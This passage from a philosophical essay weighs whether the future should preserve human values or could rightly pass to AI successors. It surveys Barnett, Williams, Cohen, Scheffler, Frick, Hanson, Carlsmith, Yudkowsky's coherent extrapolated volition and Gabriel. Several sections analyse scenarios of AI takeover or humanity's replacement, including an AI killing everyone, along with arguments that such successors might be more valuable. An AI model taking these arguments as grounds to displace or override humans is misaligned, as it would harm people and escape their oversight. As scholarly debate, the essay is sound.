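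Even if the two futures did look equal on average, keeping human control would have the advantage of being easier to undo. Suppose the human future is certainly worth 1 and the AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, so both are worth 1 on average. People who keep control until they learn which kind of AI they have can hand over the world if the AI future is worth 2 and refuse if it is worth 0. Keeping control is then worth 1.5 on average. Christiano gave essentially this reason for preferring aligned AI even to an AI that was probably a good successor, since aligned AI would leave people free to think for longer before making an irreversible decision.

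Barnett objects that this argument assumes people would use the option well, when they might refuse to give up power however good the AI was. Frequent refusal would reduce the advantage but not remove it. Suppose that people who learn that the AI future is worth 2 hand over the world only one time in five. They then get 1.2 on average, and if the AI future is worth 0 they keep their 1, for an overall average of 1.1. The advantage disappears if they never hand over, or if the harm from waiting outweighs the value of the knowledge. Barnett thinks waiting would do great harm to people now alive, some of whom would die before AI could produce treatments that might have saved them. He also doubts that people would use the time to make AI systems more ethical, since they might use it to secure their own dominance.

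Barnett's critics can accept that people may waste the time and still ask for more care than he wants. A commenter on his essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* pointed out that if both humans and unaligned AI would waste most of the universe's resources, as Barnett seems to think, then anyone who could do better could create a huge amount of value. On his own premises, it would then be better to persuade humanity to hand over most of those resources to an AI successor chosen for its moral views. A reader of his later reflection similarly suggested studying which traits make AI systems peaceful and cooperative before such systems become powerful. Under both proposals, people would choose an AI deliberately rather than accept whichever comes first, without giving humans a special status.

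Survey figures posted in reply to Barnett also count against his suspicion that a bias towards humans explains most of the concern about AI. The survey asked effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, whether most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital or other nonbiological minds. Overall, 22.2% agreed and about 47% disagreed, but among those who rated AI risks a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. This suggests that their concern does not depend on thinking that only humans count. They could still be biased, because someone can value digital minds in general and be unfair to the ones likely to exist.

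The few numerical estimates are closer together than one would expect from the debate. Christiano guessed in 2018 that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though he thought more reflection could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. In the online exchange about takeover, the participant who worried more about it valued AI control at 10 to 30% of human control. The other valued a future where unaligned AI is built immediately at 15% of one where aligned AI is built immediately. This participant cared little about humanity as a species but did care about the people and communities that exist now, so the estimate was not purely impartial.

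All these numbers are guesses, and they may agree only because people in the same circle have read the same essays. The same two participants disagreed about why AI scored so low. The one who feared takeover would much rather have given the universe to aliens than to AI, and put the value of alien control at 50 to 90% of that of human control, because aliens would have evolved in a situation somewhat like ours. The other found this bizarre, since AI systems learn from human writing and aliens don't.

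## Whether we may favour our own values because they are ours

If a father can save only one of two drowning children, and one of them is his, he will save his own without asking which child would have the happier life. Few people think this is wrong. Supporters of the preservation criterion could claim a similar right to favour human values. Even if Barnett is correct that an AI civilisation might contain as much well-being as a human one, they could prefer the human one because it is theirs.

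The difficulty with favouring our own values because they are ours is that racists say much the same about their race. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" for a bias towards the interests of one's own species over those of other species. According to *Science and Speciesism*, critics of this bias rely on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whichever species has them.

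Bernard Williams, G. A. Cohen, Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have each defended a preference for what is human, or for what already exists. None of them was writing mainly about AI. Their arguments may support preserving human beings, human practices such as music and marriage, or the content of human values, which machines could in principle share. The difference matters because the world of musical machines keeps much of that content but has no human beings.

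### Loyalty to humanity

Williams, an English moral philosopher, answered the charge of speciesism in *The Human Prejudice*. He thought that the universe does not rank creatures by importance, so humans cannot be high or low in such a ranking. In his view, people can say only that humans matter more *to us*, which is unsurprising because the people saying it are human. Critics often suppose that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans are more important in absolute terms. Renaissance Christians could believe that, because they thought God took a special interest in humanity. Williams thought that even Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about how tiny human life is in a vast cosmos, was judging humanity by a cosmic standard that does not exist.

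Critics also object that "it's a human being" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams replied that people use the two reasons differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually brought in other claims, such as that black people were less intelligent, and those claims were false. Rescuers who hear that there are people in a burning building do not add any such claim. They could mention that humans have language and culture, but then they would have to explain why these are better than the remarkable variety of insects. Williams thought they could only answer that language and culture matter to them, and that human beings do too. Singer holds that killing is more serious when the victim is self-aware and rational, but Williams asked why those properties should count if being human does not.

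*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on Williams's essay, raises two good objections to it. First, rescuers would make less effort for someone in a permanent vegetative state, so an individual's properties seem to matter. Second, critics of speciesism do not need a cosmic point of view either, since someone who thinks a pig's pain is as bad as a child's is a human being with a human opinion. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity need not involve a mistake about the universe, but not whether it is more like loyalty to friends or to a race. He admits that lies and violence often accompany loyalty to a group.

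Williams also attacks the impartial standard itself. Utilitarians often ask what an ideal observer who took in everyone's suffering equally would want. Williams thinks that taking in all the world's suffering for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both answered that the observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams with a scene from Dostoevsky in which a character refuses to make everyone happy by torturing one child to death. Grau suggests that an observer who resembled a real person might likewise feel that no amount of joy made up for the suffering. He may be right, but an impartial standard needs only the kind of fairness that a judge can show without feeling every prisoner's despair.

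Williams ends with a story about aliens. They are kind, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies, and they have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble. They propose to rid humanity, painlessly, of its prejudices and some of its cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams then supposes these fair-minded aliens decide that things will never go well in this part of the universe until humans are gone, and asks readers which side they are on. Someone who rejects all loyalty to the species might have to agree with the aliens, or at least wonder whether refusing was just selfish.

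Singer, whom Grau quotes, replies that he would be on "the side that does what is right", even against his own species. He adds that it is far-fetched to imagine a fair judge finding no alternative to removing humanity. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, but Grau points out that this gives up on the moral justification Williams had asked for. An AI that offered to improve us would present the same choice, and we would also have to find out whether it was fair-minded. Singer's answer is consistent, but anyone who cannot accept it probably already has some loyalty to humanity.

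This loyalty is mainly to human beings, and to their practices when outsiders want to change them. How far it extends depends on who counts as human. Savulescu imagines learning that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us would not be very bothered, so he concludes that species membership cannot be what matters. Grau answers that "human being" in this debate is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, and that it would still include our silicon neighbours.

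That is a good reply to the complaint that Williams cares about chromosomes, but it makes the boundary between humans and others less secure. If friends and colleagues could turn out to be silicon and still be human in the sense that matters, some of the musical machines might be too. Williams seems to have allowed for this. In a lecture abstract reprinted in the blog post *Bernard Williams* (2013), he wrote that the only way forward is to argue outwards from what we care about, and to consider who might belong with "us".

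### Keeping what already exists

Suppose a museum owns a good painting, and a machine could destroy it and produce a slightly better one. Someone who cared only about the total value of the collection would switch the machine on, but many people would hesitate. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them.

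Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount or type of value it has. A person can value it as the particular thing it is, as an art lover may want this painting to survive, not just an equally good one. Or they can value it because of a personal connection, as many people value an old family table. He adds, more briefly, that people have to accept some things as given.

This defence does not require the human future to be the better one. If the human future is worth 1,000 units and an AI future 1,010, a conservative can keep the human one and accept the loss of 10. Cohen called conservatism an expensive taste for this reason. But the loss could be much larger, since an AI future might be worth a million units if an AI civilisation made far better use of billions of galaxies. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, the blogger Harry (2007) reports that Cohen declined to say how far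 people should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Finding Oneself in the Other*, also describes his bias as non-absolute. Cohen therefore gives a reason against replacing humanity for a small gain, but someone who thinks the gain would be enormous can accept his whole argument and still favour replacement.

A fuller account of value may also be enough to explain the bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a value. A medieval cathedral is then worth more than a perfect copy, so replacing it would be a loss even without the bias. Human civilisation has a long history that no new civilisation could copy. But successors who grew out of human civilisation, and regarded the human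 past as their own, might continue that history, much as the present inhabitants of Rome continue the city's.

In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) bases the reason to preserve things on people's psychological attachments. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment hurts. This explains why a widow keeps her husband's worn-out coat when she could afford a better one. But it is a fragile defence of human values, because a technology that painlessly altered people's attachments would remove the reason to preserve those values. The fiftieth generation has lost friendship and humour but feels no such pain, because it does not miss them.

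Cohen argues for preserving existing valuable things. These include many human practices, and humanity itself if it is valuable, but he gives no special protection to the content of human values. On his view, losing the tea ceremony would be a loss even if people replaced it with an equally good ceremony. He does not defend old practices that have no value, so the fact that slavery was old was never a reason to keep it. People who use Cohen's argument must therefore judge which parts of the present are good.

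In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) ask whether Cohen's view raises a new challenge to human enhancement technologies. The answer seems to depend on the enhancement. A drug that kept old people's memories intact would preserve something valuable, but one that replaced a person's character with a better one would resemble the machine in the museum.

Cohen can answer the charge of speciesism more easily than Williams can, because his bias applies to valuable things of every kind, including forests and whales. But that also means it would protect human values less after a takeover, because once a valuable AI civilisation existed, a conservative would have a reason to keep it, even against people who wanted to restore something better.

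### Wanting what we value to last

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last. If a woman said she loved folk songs but would not mind if nobody ever sang one again after tonight, most people would doubt that she loved them. Much of what people value consists of human activity or depends on it, such as dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, and extinction would end all of it at once. Scheffler also argues that if people knew extinction was near, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what now gives their lives value. Someone planting an avenue of oaks, for example, might well stop.

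This argument most directly protects human practices, and it protects human beings because they carry on those practices. It also comes closer than Williams's or Cohen's to protecting the content of human values, since people want the things they value to last. It is hard to say whether machines could satisfy that wish. An AI that learned folk songs from old singers, changed a few verses and taught them to younger AI systems would be doing what human apprentices do, unlike an AI that played recordings in an empty hall. Someone who cared about the songs could welcome the first AI as a successor, but someone who cared about family celebrations might find that no machine could carry on what mattered, because they wanted their own descendants to be the ones celebrating.

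Valuing something does not always mean wanting it to last indefinitely. Parents delight in the way their two-year-old talks but would be alarmed if the child still talked that way at ten. They presumably still want there to be other two-year-olds, so Scheffler can accept the example if he takes valuing something to involve wanting that kind of thing to last, rather than the particular instance.

A more serious problem is that people also want bad things to last. Slaveholders valued their way of life and wanted their grandchildren to enjoy it, but that gave nobody a reason to preserve it. Scheffler explains why the loss of human practices would matter to those who value them. To show that it would matter more generally, someone who defends preserving these practices also has to argue that they are worth valuing. AI systems that valued practices of their own would presumably want those to last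 too, so the fact that we want to preserve what we value is no reason to favour our practices over theirs.

### Humanity as valuable for its own sake

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them if humanity continues. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two explanations of why that matters. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response to that value is to sustain humanity.

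These explanations can lead to opposite judgements about AI. If the number of happy lives is what matters, a trillion happy machines would be better than ten billion happy people. If humanity has final value, people have a reason to keep it going however many machines there are.

Frick also discusses the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself make the world better or worse. Someone who holds this view cannot object to extinction on the grounds that it prevents future happy lives, but could still think that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

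The philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", because a neutral addition can cancel out a harm. Suppose Ann lives alone with a well-being of 5. Adding Bob at 4 is neutral, so the result is not worse than Ann alone. Now suppose that a world with Ann at 4 and Bob at 6 is better than the one with Ann at 5 and Bob at 4, because its total is 10 instead of 9. This new world can't be worse than Ann alone, because then the world with Bob at 4 would be even worse, which contradicts neutrality. So the new world is not worse than Ann alone, even though Ann has lost something and adding Bob was supposed to be neutral. By the same reasoning, a large number of new AI minds might cancel out harm to living people, even for someone who sees no value in creating them.

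Frick's argument supports preserving human beings as a group, but on its own it gives little reason to preserve human practices or the content of human values. The five million people in the reserve keep humanity going for as long as the planet lasts, so their future is acceptable if survival is all that humanity's value requires. A defender could answer that humanity has final value as a civilisation that governs itself and makes things, in which case the reserve preserves only a remnant of it.

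If certain traits make humanity valuable, though, machines may turn out to have them too. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They conclude that if humanity faced extinction, it should try to create artificial successors to preserve and pass on its value. One option would be humanoid robots that learn our most important characteristics by imitation. They even consider a superintelligent AI that has replaced all humans as a possible "super-successor", and compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some good and some bad.

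Lavazza and Vilaça draw on Guy Kahane's argument that if nothing outside the Earth has value, life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe. Williams would have rejected this talk of cosmic significance. The argument also gives machines as strong a claim as humans if they too are sentient or rational.

Frick's defenders therefore face a dilemma. If humanity matters because it is conscious and rational, conscious and rational machines could replace it. But if they say it matters simply as humanity, critics will ask whether this is speciesism. They can fairly reply that they are not ranking species, since one can also think whales valuable for their own sake. This reply is enough until humanity and its successors compete for the same planet and someone has to decide which should give way.

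### What each view of extinction implies about replacement

The philosopher Émile Torres divides views about human extinction into three groups, using a distinction between *going* extinct and *being* extinct. Going extinct is the process in which the last people die, and being extinct is the condition afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, that absence would be better than humanity's continued existence.

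Each group would judge AI successors differently, and the judgement also depends on how the replacement happened.

| View | AI kills everyone and carries on alone | People freely stop having children and AI carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths. | Not bad, if nobody suffers or dies early because of it. |
| **Further-loss** | Terrible for the same reasons, and also for whatever the successors fail to continue. | Bad to the extent that the successors lack what mattered about humanity. |
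| **Pro-extinctionist** | Most supporters condemn the killing, though they think the absence of humans afterwards is an improvement. | Good that humanity has ended, though the successors may bring the same problems. |

Torres, who mostly favours an equivalence view, imagines an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children. If its arguments were good and it coerced nobody, supporters of equivalence views would presumably have no objection. A contractualist, who judges acts by whether people could reasonably reject the principles that allow them, can reach the same conclusion, because on that theory extinction is not wrong if it has no unwelcome effect on anyone alive. In contrast, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

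An equivalence view still gives reasons to worry about AI. Torres suggests that people who knew they were the last might suffer a despair that no ordinary disaster causes, which is close to Scheffler's prediction. In practice, it would also be hard to tell good arguments from manipulation by a system much cleverer than its audience. But the view leaves little room for regretting the loss of values in itself. If people lose their values gradually and nobody suffers as a result, the view gives no grounds for condemning the change.

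Williams, Cohen, Scheffler and Frick can all support further-loss views, but they disagree about what the loss would be. For Frick, the musical machines might be a complete loss of humanity, while someone who follows Scheffler might find that much of what people valued had survived. Some longtermists avoid the question by defining "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, much as Bostrom counts all intelligent life from Earth as humanity. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent extinction even if one hopes for a successor that the other would find repugnant.

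Even supporters of human extinction have reasons to object to AI successors. David Benatar argues that it is better never to have existed, because the absence of pain is good but the absence of pleasure is not bad. His reasoning applies equally to machines that feel pain. Some environmentalists want humanity to disappear for the sake of other species, but this would not help those species if machines covered the fields with power stations.

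### Hanson on descendants

Most of these arguments treat AI systems as outsiders, but Hanson, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, counts future AI systems as our descendants. He argues that evolved creatures indulge their descendants even when they are different, while being wary of even similar rivals living alongside them. He thinks future AI systems deserve the same indulgence as other descendants.

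He means this literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he explains, a descendant is something that an earlier thing caused and that resembles it, including in its tendency to cause more things of the same kind. DNA is only one way for this to happen. Human evolution has long been mostly cultural, so a pupil who picks up a teacher's habits is the teacher's descendant too.

Hanson says that even a pebble that knocks another pebble forward has a descendant in this sense, but not a valuable one, because the second pebble inherits almost nothing and soon stops. A novel that leads other people to write similar ones is a better example. The descendants that most deserve indulgence inherit many features, need support, do little harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AI systems seem to fit this description well, because they are taking in nearly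 everything they can from human culture.

Replies to the essay objected that biologists use "descendant" for offspring, and that applying the word more widely does not change how people feel. People love their children because of instinct and tradition, neither of which has prepared them to love AI systems, especially ones that might end the human line. They are also more attached to particular people, and to humanity because of shared experiences, than to descendants in general. One reply added that AI systems have such different brains and bodies that they might as well be alien invaders. That goes too far if AI systems have learned language, jokes and moral ideas from us, but it is fair to say that they do not inherit everything people hope to pass on.

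The bigger gap in the argument is that it moves from how evolved creatures behave to how people should behave. Evolution may explain why parents indulge their children, but it also explains why people distrust strangers, and that doesn't justify the distrust. Some of Hanson's conditions also have little to do with what parents care about. For example, an infertile daughter will have no lineage of her own, but her parents don't love her any less.

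Hanson's condition about harm is more convincing, but it rules out the case people fear most, because an AI that killed humanity would harm all of humanity's other descendants. Even indulgent parents stop an older child from drowning the baby. His argument works better for AI systems that live peacefully among people and gradually come to differ from them. It may persuade someone who already feels that a favourite pupil carries on part of her life, and it gives her a reason to care which of her values an AI inherits.

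### If there are moral truths for an AI to find

An appeal to what people care about would carry less weight if people could be wrong about what matters. Whether they can is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Savulescu, for example, says that the badness of pain, not our disapproval of it, gives us a reason to relieve it. Anti-realists hold that there are no such truths, and many think that morality depends on the attitudes of the people making moral judgements.

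If moral realists are right, and a capable AI discovers the moral truth and acts on it, the preservation criterion would have no authority of its own. Human values would be worth keeping if they were correct, and replacing mistaken ones would be progress, as it was when Europeans stopped burning heretics.

People would still need some way to recognise the discovery. If an AI claimed that factory farming was a great wrong, many people could follow the argument from things they already believe. But if it claimed that humanity should make way for better beings, they would have to ask whether it had found a truth or made a mistake. People are more certain that killing children is wrong than of most philosophical premises, so an argument for killing everyone probably has a false premise. If moral realism is true, there is a right answer, but people and AI systems could disagree about it and each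 be confident that they were right.

The moral truth might also include reasons for loyalty. Grau points out that if some reasons hold whatever anyone wants, they could include a reason for humans to care about humanity, just as they could include one for parents to care about their children. The preservation criterion could then be correct for us by a standard that did not come from us. AI systems might have a similar reason to care about one another, and the two groups would then have moral reasons to take opposite sides.

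An AI could also know the moral truth and not care. Some philosophers doubt this, because they think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Even if they are right, an AI might accurately predict which acts are wrong without judging them wrong itself, so its makers could not count on its reluctance. We would then have some reason again to use the criterion as a practical rule, because human values include a wish to find out what is right and to do it. People often fail to act on that wish, but a future without it would come closer to the moral truth only by luck.

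If anti-realists are right, there is no such truth for an AI to find. A future full of gravel may be worse by the standards we hold or would hold after reflection, but no further fact would make it worse. Williams would say that treating this as a defeat repeats Russell's muddle, because it assumes there is some better standard that we have failed to reach. According to *Bernard Williams: Ethics from a human point of view*, he said in a late interview that he wanted to make some sense of ethics without throwing it all out for lack of an idealised version. On this view, the preservation criterion has the same authority as the rest of morality, which also lacks outside support.

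Williams's theory of reasons also suggests how an argument with an AI would go. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. Savulescu objected that, on this view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and projects as motives, and included imagination in deliberation, so most indifferent parents could come to care by deliberating soundly.

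An AI that wanted nothing except gravel might have no motive from which such thinking could start. We could call it cruel, but on Williams's theory we could not truthfully say that it had a reason to spare us. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who says that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down, because he is defending himself and not his right. Moral argument would do little to sway such an AI, so people who agreed with Williams would have to settle what it cared about before it became powerful.

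But anti-realism does not favour loyalty to humanity over impartial concern. Singer's conviction that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs is also a human attitude, and someone who still holds it after reflection may conclude from her own values that a kinder successor should replace us. The criterion would then have authority for those whose values support it, and people's values differ.

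## Whose values should count

People who say the future should preserve human values may mean their own values, those of everyone now alive, or those of humanity as a whole. Humanity's values could include what the dead cared about, what people not yet born will care about, or what everyone would care about after more thought.

A vegetarian who hopes that human values will last probably also hopes that slaughterhouses will disappear. Most people eat meat, so a future with slaughterhouses might preserve their values but not hers. She may reply that humanity would eventually agree with her, but that prediction could be wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that technology could perpetuate the values of one powerful group. The ambiguity about whose values count would then become dangerous, because that group would probably describe its own values as humanity's.

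### Whether other people would ruin the future too

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why the fragility of value should be a worry only about AI, since other people's values also differ from ours.

The argument for fragility is that two goals that lead to the same actions in everyday life can lead to quite different ones when someone pursues them as far as possible. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians and religious believers both approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality might mean having everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. This argument doesn't depend on the agent being a machine, so it should also apply to a human with the power to rearrange the universe.

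Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future like the endlessly repeated afternoon. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would be as dangerous as a misaligned AI if they still held this view after reflection. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

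People might not come to agree on values even if they thought more about them. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals. If an engineer is wrong about the strength of steel, the bridge falls down, but nothing similar happens to someone who values the wrong thing. Carlsmith points out that the same is true of humans, whose values are also a jumble of impulses that each person sorts out differently. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you can trust only your present self, because a book or a love affair might change your values slightly by next week.

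Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him needs a reason to think the differences between people are tolerable, and that reason may also apply to some AI systems.

Part of the answer may be that many human disagreements are about how much weight to give shared values. Two parents who argue about bedtime both want their child to be healthy and happy. Such differences can be nearly harmless, as in the earlier example with weights of 60% and 40%. Other disagreements are more serious. A person who values only pleasure gives no weight to truth, and a zealot who cares only about saving souls may give none to freedom. So the fragility argument counts against some people, though probably not most.

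A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a different objection. If adding powerful beings with different values always makes our situation worse, ordinary population growth must be bad for us too. Each person has about a tenth as much relative power in a world of eight billion people as in one of 800 million, yet few of us would be better off in the smaller world. The reader admitted that the comparison would fail if AI systems turned out to be warlike or to unite against humans, which they might.

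The objection fits Carlsmith's own view that the danger comes largely from giving anyone complete control. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's power restrain them. But dividing power helps only if some of those who hold it care about good things and are strong enough to protect them.

### Shared needs and further thought

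Human nature might provide enough common ground. In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) propose five values that they think human existence depends on: survival, survival across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that if humanity chose the opposite of any of these, it would die out, leaving nobody to value anything. The five values apply to groups, so a childless monk does not violate them.

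Most people could probably accept this list, but it settles few of their disagreements. For example, a slave-owning empire can feed itself, raise and educate children, and know enough about the world to last for centuries. Hou and Green accept that the five values need more specific principles to guide an AI, but people disagree about those principles. Their argument also moves too quickly from what people need in order to value anything to what they should value. Someone who thinks the Earth would be better with only forests and whales is not contradicting herself, even though nobody in that world would share her view.

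If people knew more and thought for longer, they would probably settle their disagreements about facts, but perhaps not their disagreements about values. A good map may change the mind of a villager who opposes a dam because she thinks it will flood her house, but it won't persuade one who opposes it because the river is sacred. Carlsmith calls the idea that people would broadly agree on reflection a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. People also want many things for themselves and their families, and even if Bob and Sally both thought clearly, he would still want his own success and she would want hers.

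In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely people are to agree on what is good. They compare near-best futures to aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. People would aim at the best future in this way only if most decision-makers agreed about what is good, were right about it and wanted to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this will happen, because a moral truth, if there is one, may be too strange to motivate people, and without one, people with different starting points may never reach the same demanding ideal. They put more hope in compromise between groups that still disagree.

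### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is a well-known proposal for finding whatever agreement exists beneath people's present opinions. It suggests that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean roughly what a person would choose if they were not making a mistake. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants.

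The procedure starts with everyone now alive. The AI models their minds in as much detail as it needs, then predicts how their wishes would change under four idealised conditions.

| If people… | What this corrects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **knew more** | False beliefs | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B. |
| **thought faster** | Hasty or limited reasoning | After another week's thought, someone with a complicated plan for reaching a banana finds a simple one. |
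| **were more the people they wished they were** | Impulses they reject in themselves | Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. His volition leaves the murder out. |
| **had grown up farther together** | Isolation from other people | Fred's views develop through contact with others and not alone in a padded cell. |

The AI also ignores any desire that people would not want it to count. It then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement between people's idealised wishes. Unlike in a vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where people just have different tastes, as with pizza toppings, the AI leaves them alone. If it cannot find any coherent wishes, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

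In Yudkowsky's original design, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI might then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill their lives with them. This partly answers the earlier worry about an AI that acts at once on a forecast that people will stop favouring their own children, because a conclusion so far from what people now think would give the AI little authority to act. But Yudkowsky was already reconsidering these rules as he wrote, because he did not want them to make a flawed first design too hard to replace. He intended the procedure as a starting point that could rewrite itself, or switch itself off, if people would want that.

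Yudkowsky defends including everyone with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They could more usefully advise him to rely on what he would think if he were wiser, rather than on his present opinions, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow the same advice himself.

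He also considers giving each person their own idealised wish. He rejects this as a first step because a collective procedure could later decide to let everyone go their own way, whereas separate wishes could not combine to redesign the system. Babies are another difficulty, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and an AI that served only the baby's own volition might turn the baby into something very strange.

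### Where the procedure could fail

Yudkowsky worried that extrapolation might show most people to be selfish, with perhaps only 20% of humanity caring about fairness even under the idealised conditions. The other 80% could then allow anyone with a computer to create conscious minds and torture them, since this would not harm the people making the rules. He considered this a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

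The main safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project. But a judge could mistake progress for disaster. Many Americans in 1800, including most who opposed slavery, would have been horrified by interracial marriage.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds a more elaborate check. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project and let them accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. The contributors would then vote again, and a second rejection would stop the project. This check could prevent a cruel majority from getting its way, but it would give a veto to a small group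 that might be no kinder.

Counting everyone equally is also controversial. A commenter on the Arbital page imagined a rich woman who wants people to count in proportion to their present influence, and a traditionalist who wants to include everyone who has ever lived. The proposal is partly meant to avoid a fight over AI. The commenter argued that this would normally mean giving powerful people enough influence that they had no reason to oppose the project, but equal weights would take most of their influence away. Equal weighting may therefore provoke conflict even if it is the fairest arrangement.

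In practice, nobody knows how to make such predictions, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. According to Arbital, the proposal is unsuitable for a first superintelligent AI and makes sense only after people have learned to control systems with more limited tasks. Even then, most people would have to trust the AI's prediction of what they would want.

### Fair principles instead of true values

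In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes the technical problem of putting values into an AI from the normative problem of choosing them. He argues that the main normative task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover which moral beliefs are true.

He discusses three ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for different reasons, as many religions and philosophies support basic human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. The third is to combine people's views through voting and public debate.

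Suppose an AI assistant is used in a country where many people think leaving the national religion is a grave sin. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would try to predict what believers and unbelievers would want if they were wiser. Under Gabriel's approach, people would look for a rule that both groups could accept with their current beliefs. One such rule might be that the assistant explains the religion's teaching accurately to anyone who asks, but never reports a doubter to the police. Believers might accept this because they would want the same protection in a country where they were the minority.

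An advantage of this approach is that people can read the rule, argue about it and change it. But present agreement can leave out people whom everyone in power ignores, as a consensus of European rulers in 1500 might have left out slaves. The veil of ignorance handles that case better, because few people would choose slavery if they might turn out to be slaves. Someone still has to decide who is behind the veil, though, and fairness is itself a value that some people rank below obedience to God.

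### Dividing a hundred galaxies

Fair rules for an assistant don't settle what people should do with resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose people have 100 galaxies to divide. The "homebodies", who make up 60% of the population, want a good life near their friends, which a single galaxy would fully provide. The "expanders", the other 40%, want as many flourishing beings as possible, so each extra galaxy is worth as much to them as the last.

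| Method | Chance that homebodies get all they want | Average number of galaxies for expanders |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority rule, with homebodies taking everything** | 100% | 0 |
| **Lottery, with a 60% chance that homebodies take everything and a 40% chance that expanders do** | 60% | 40 |
| **Shares in proportion to population** | 100% | 40 |
| **Trade** | 100% | 99 |

Under majority rule, the homebodies can take all 100 galaxies and leave 99 of them empty. With trade, they keep the one they want and let the expanders have the rest. The homebodies lose nothing, so even a small favour in return makes the deal worthwhile for them. The expanders get 99% of what they would have had if they ruled alone. Trade works well here because the groups want such different amounts. If the homebodies also valued every galaxy equally, they would lose something with each one they gave up.

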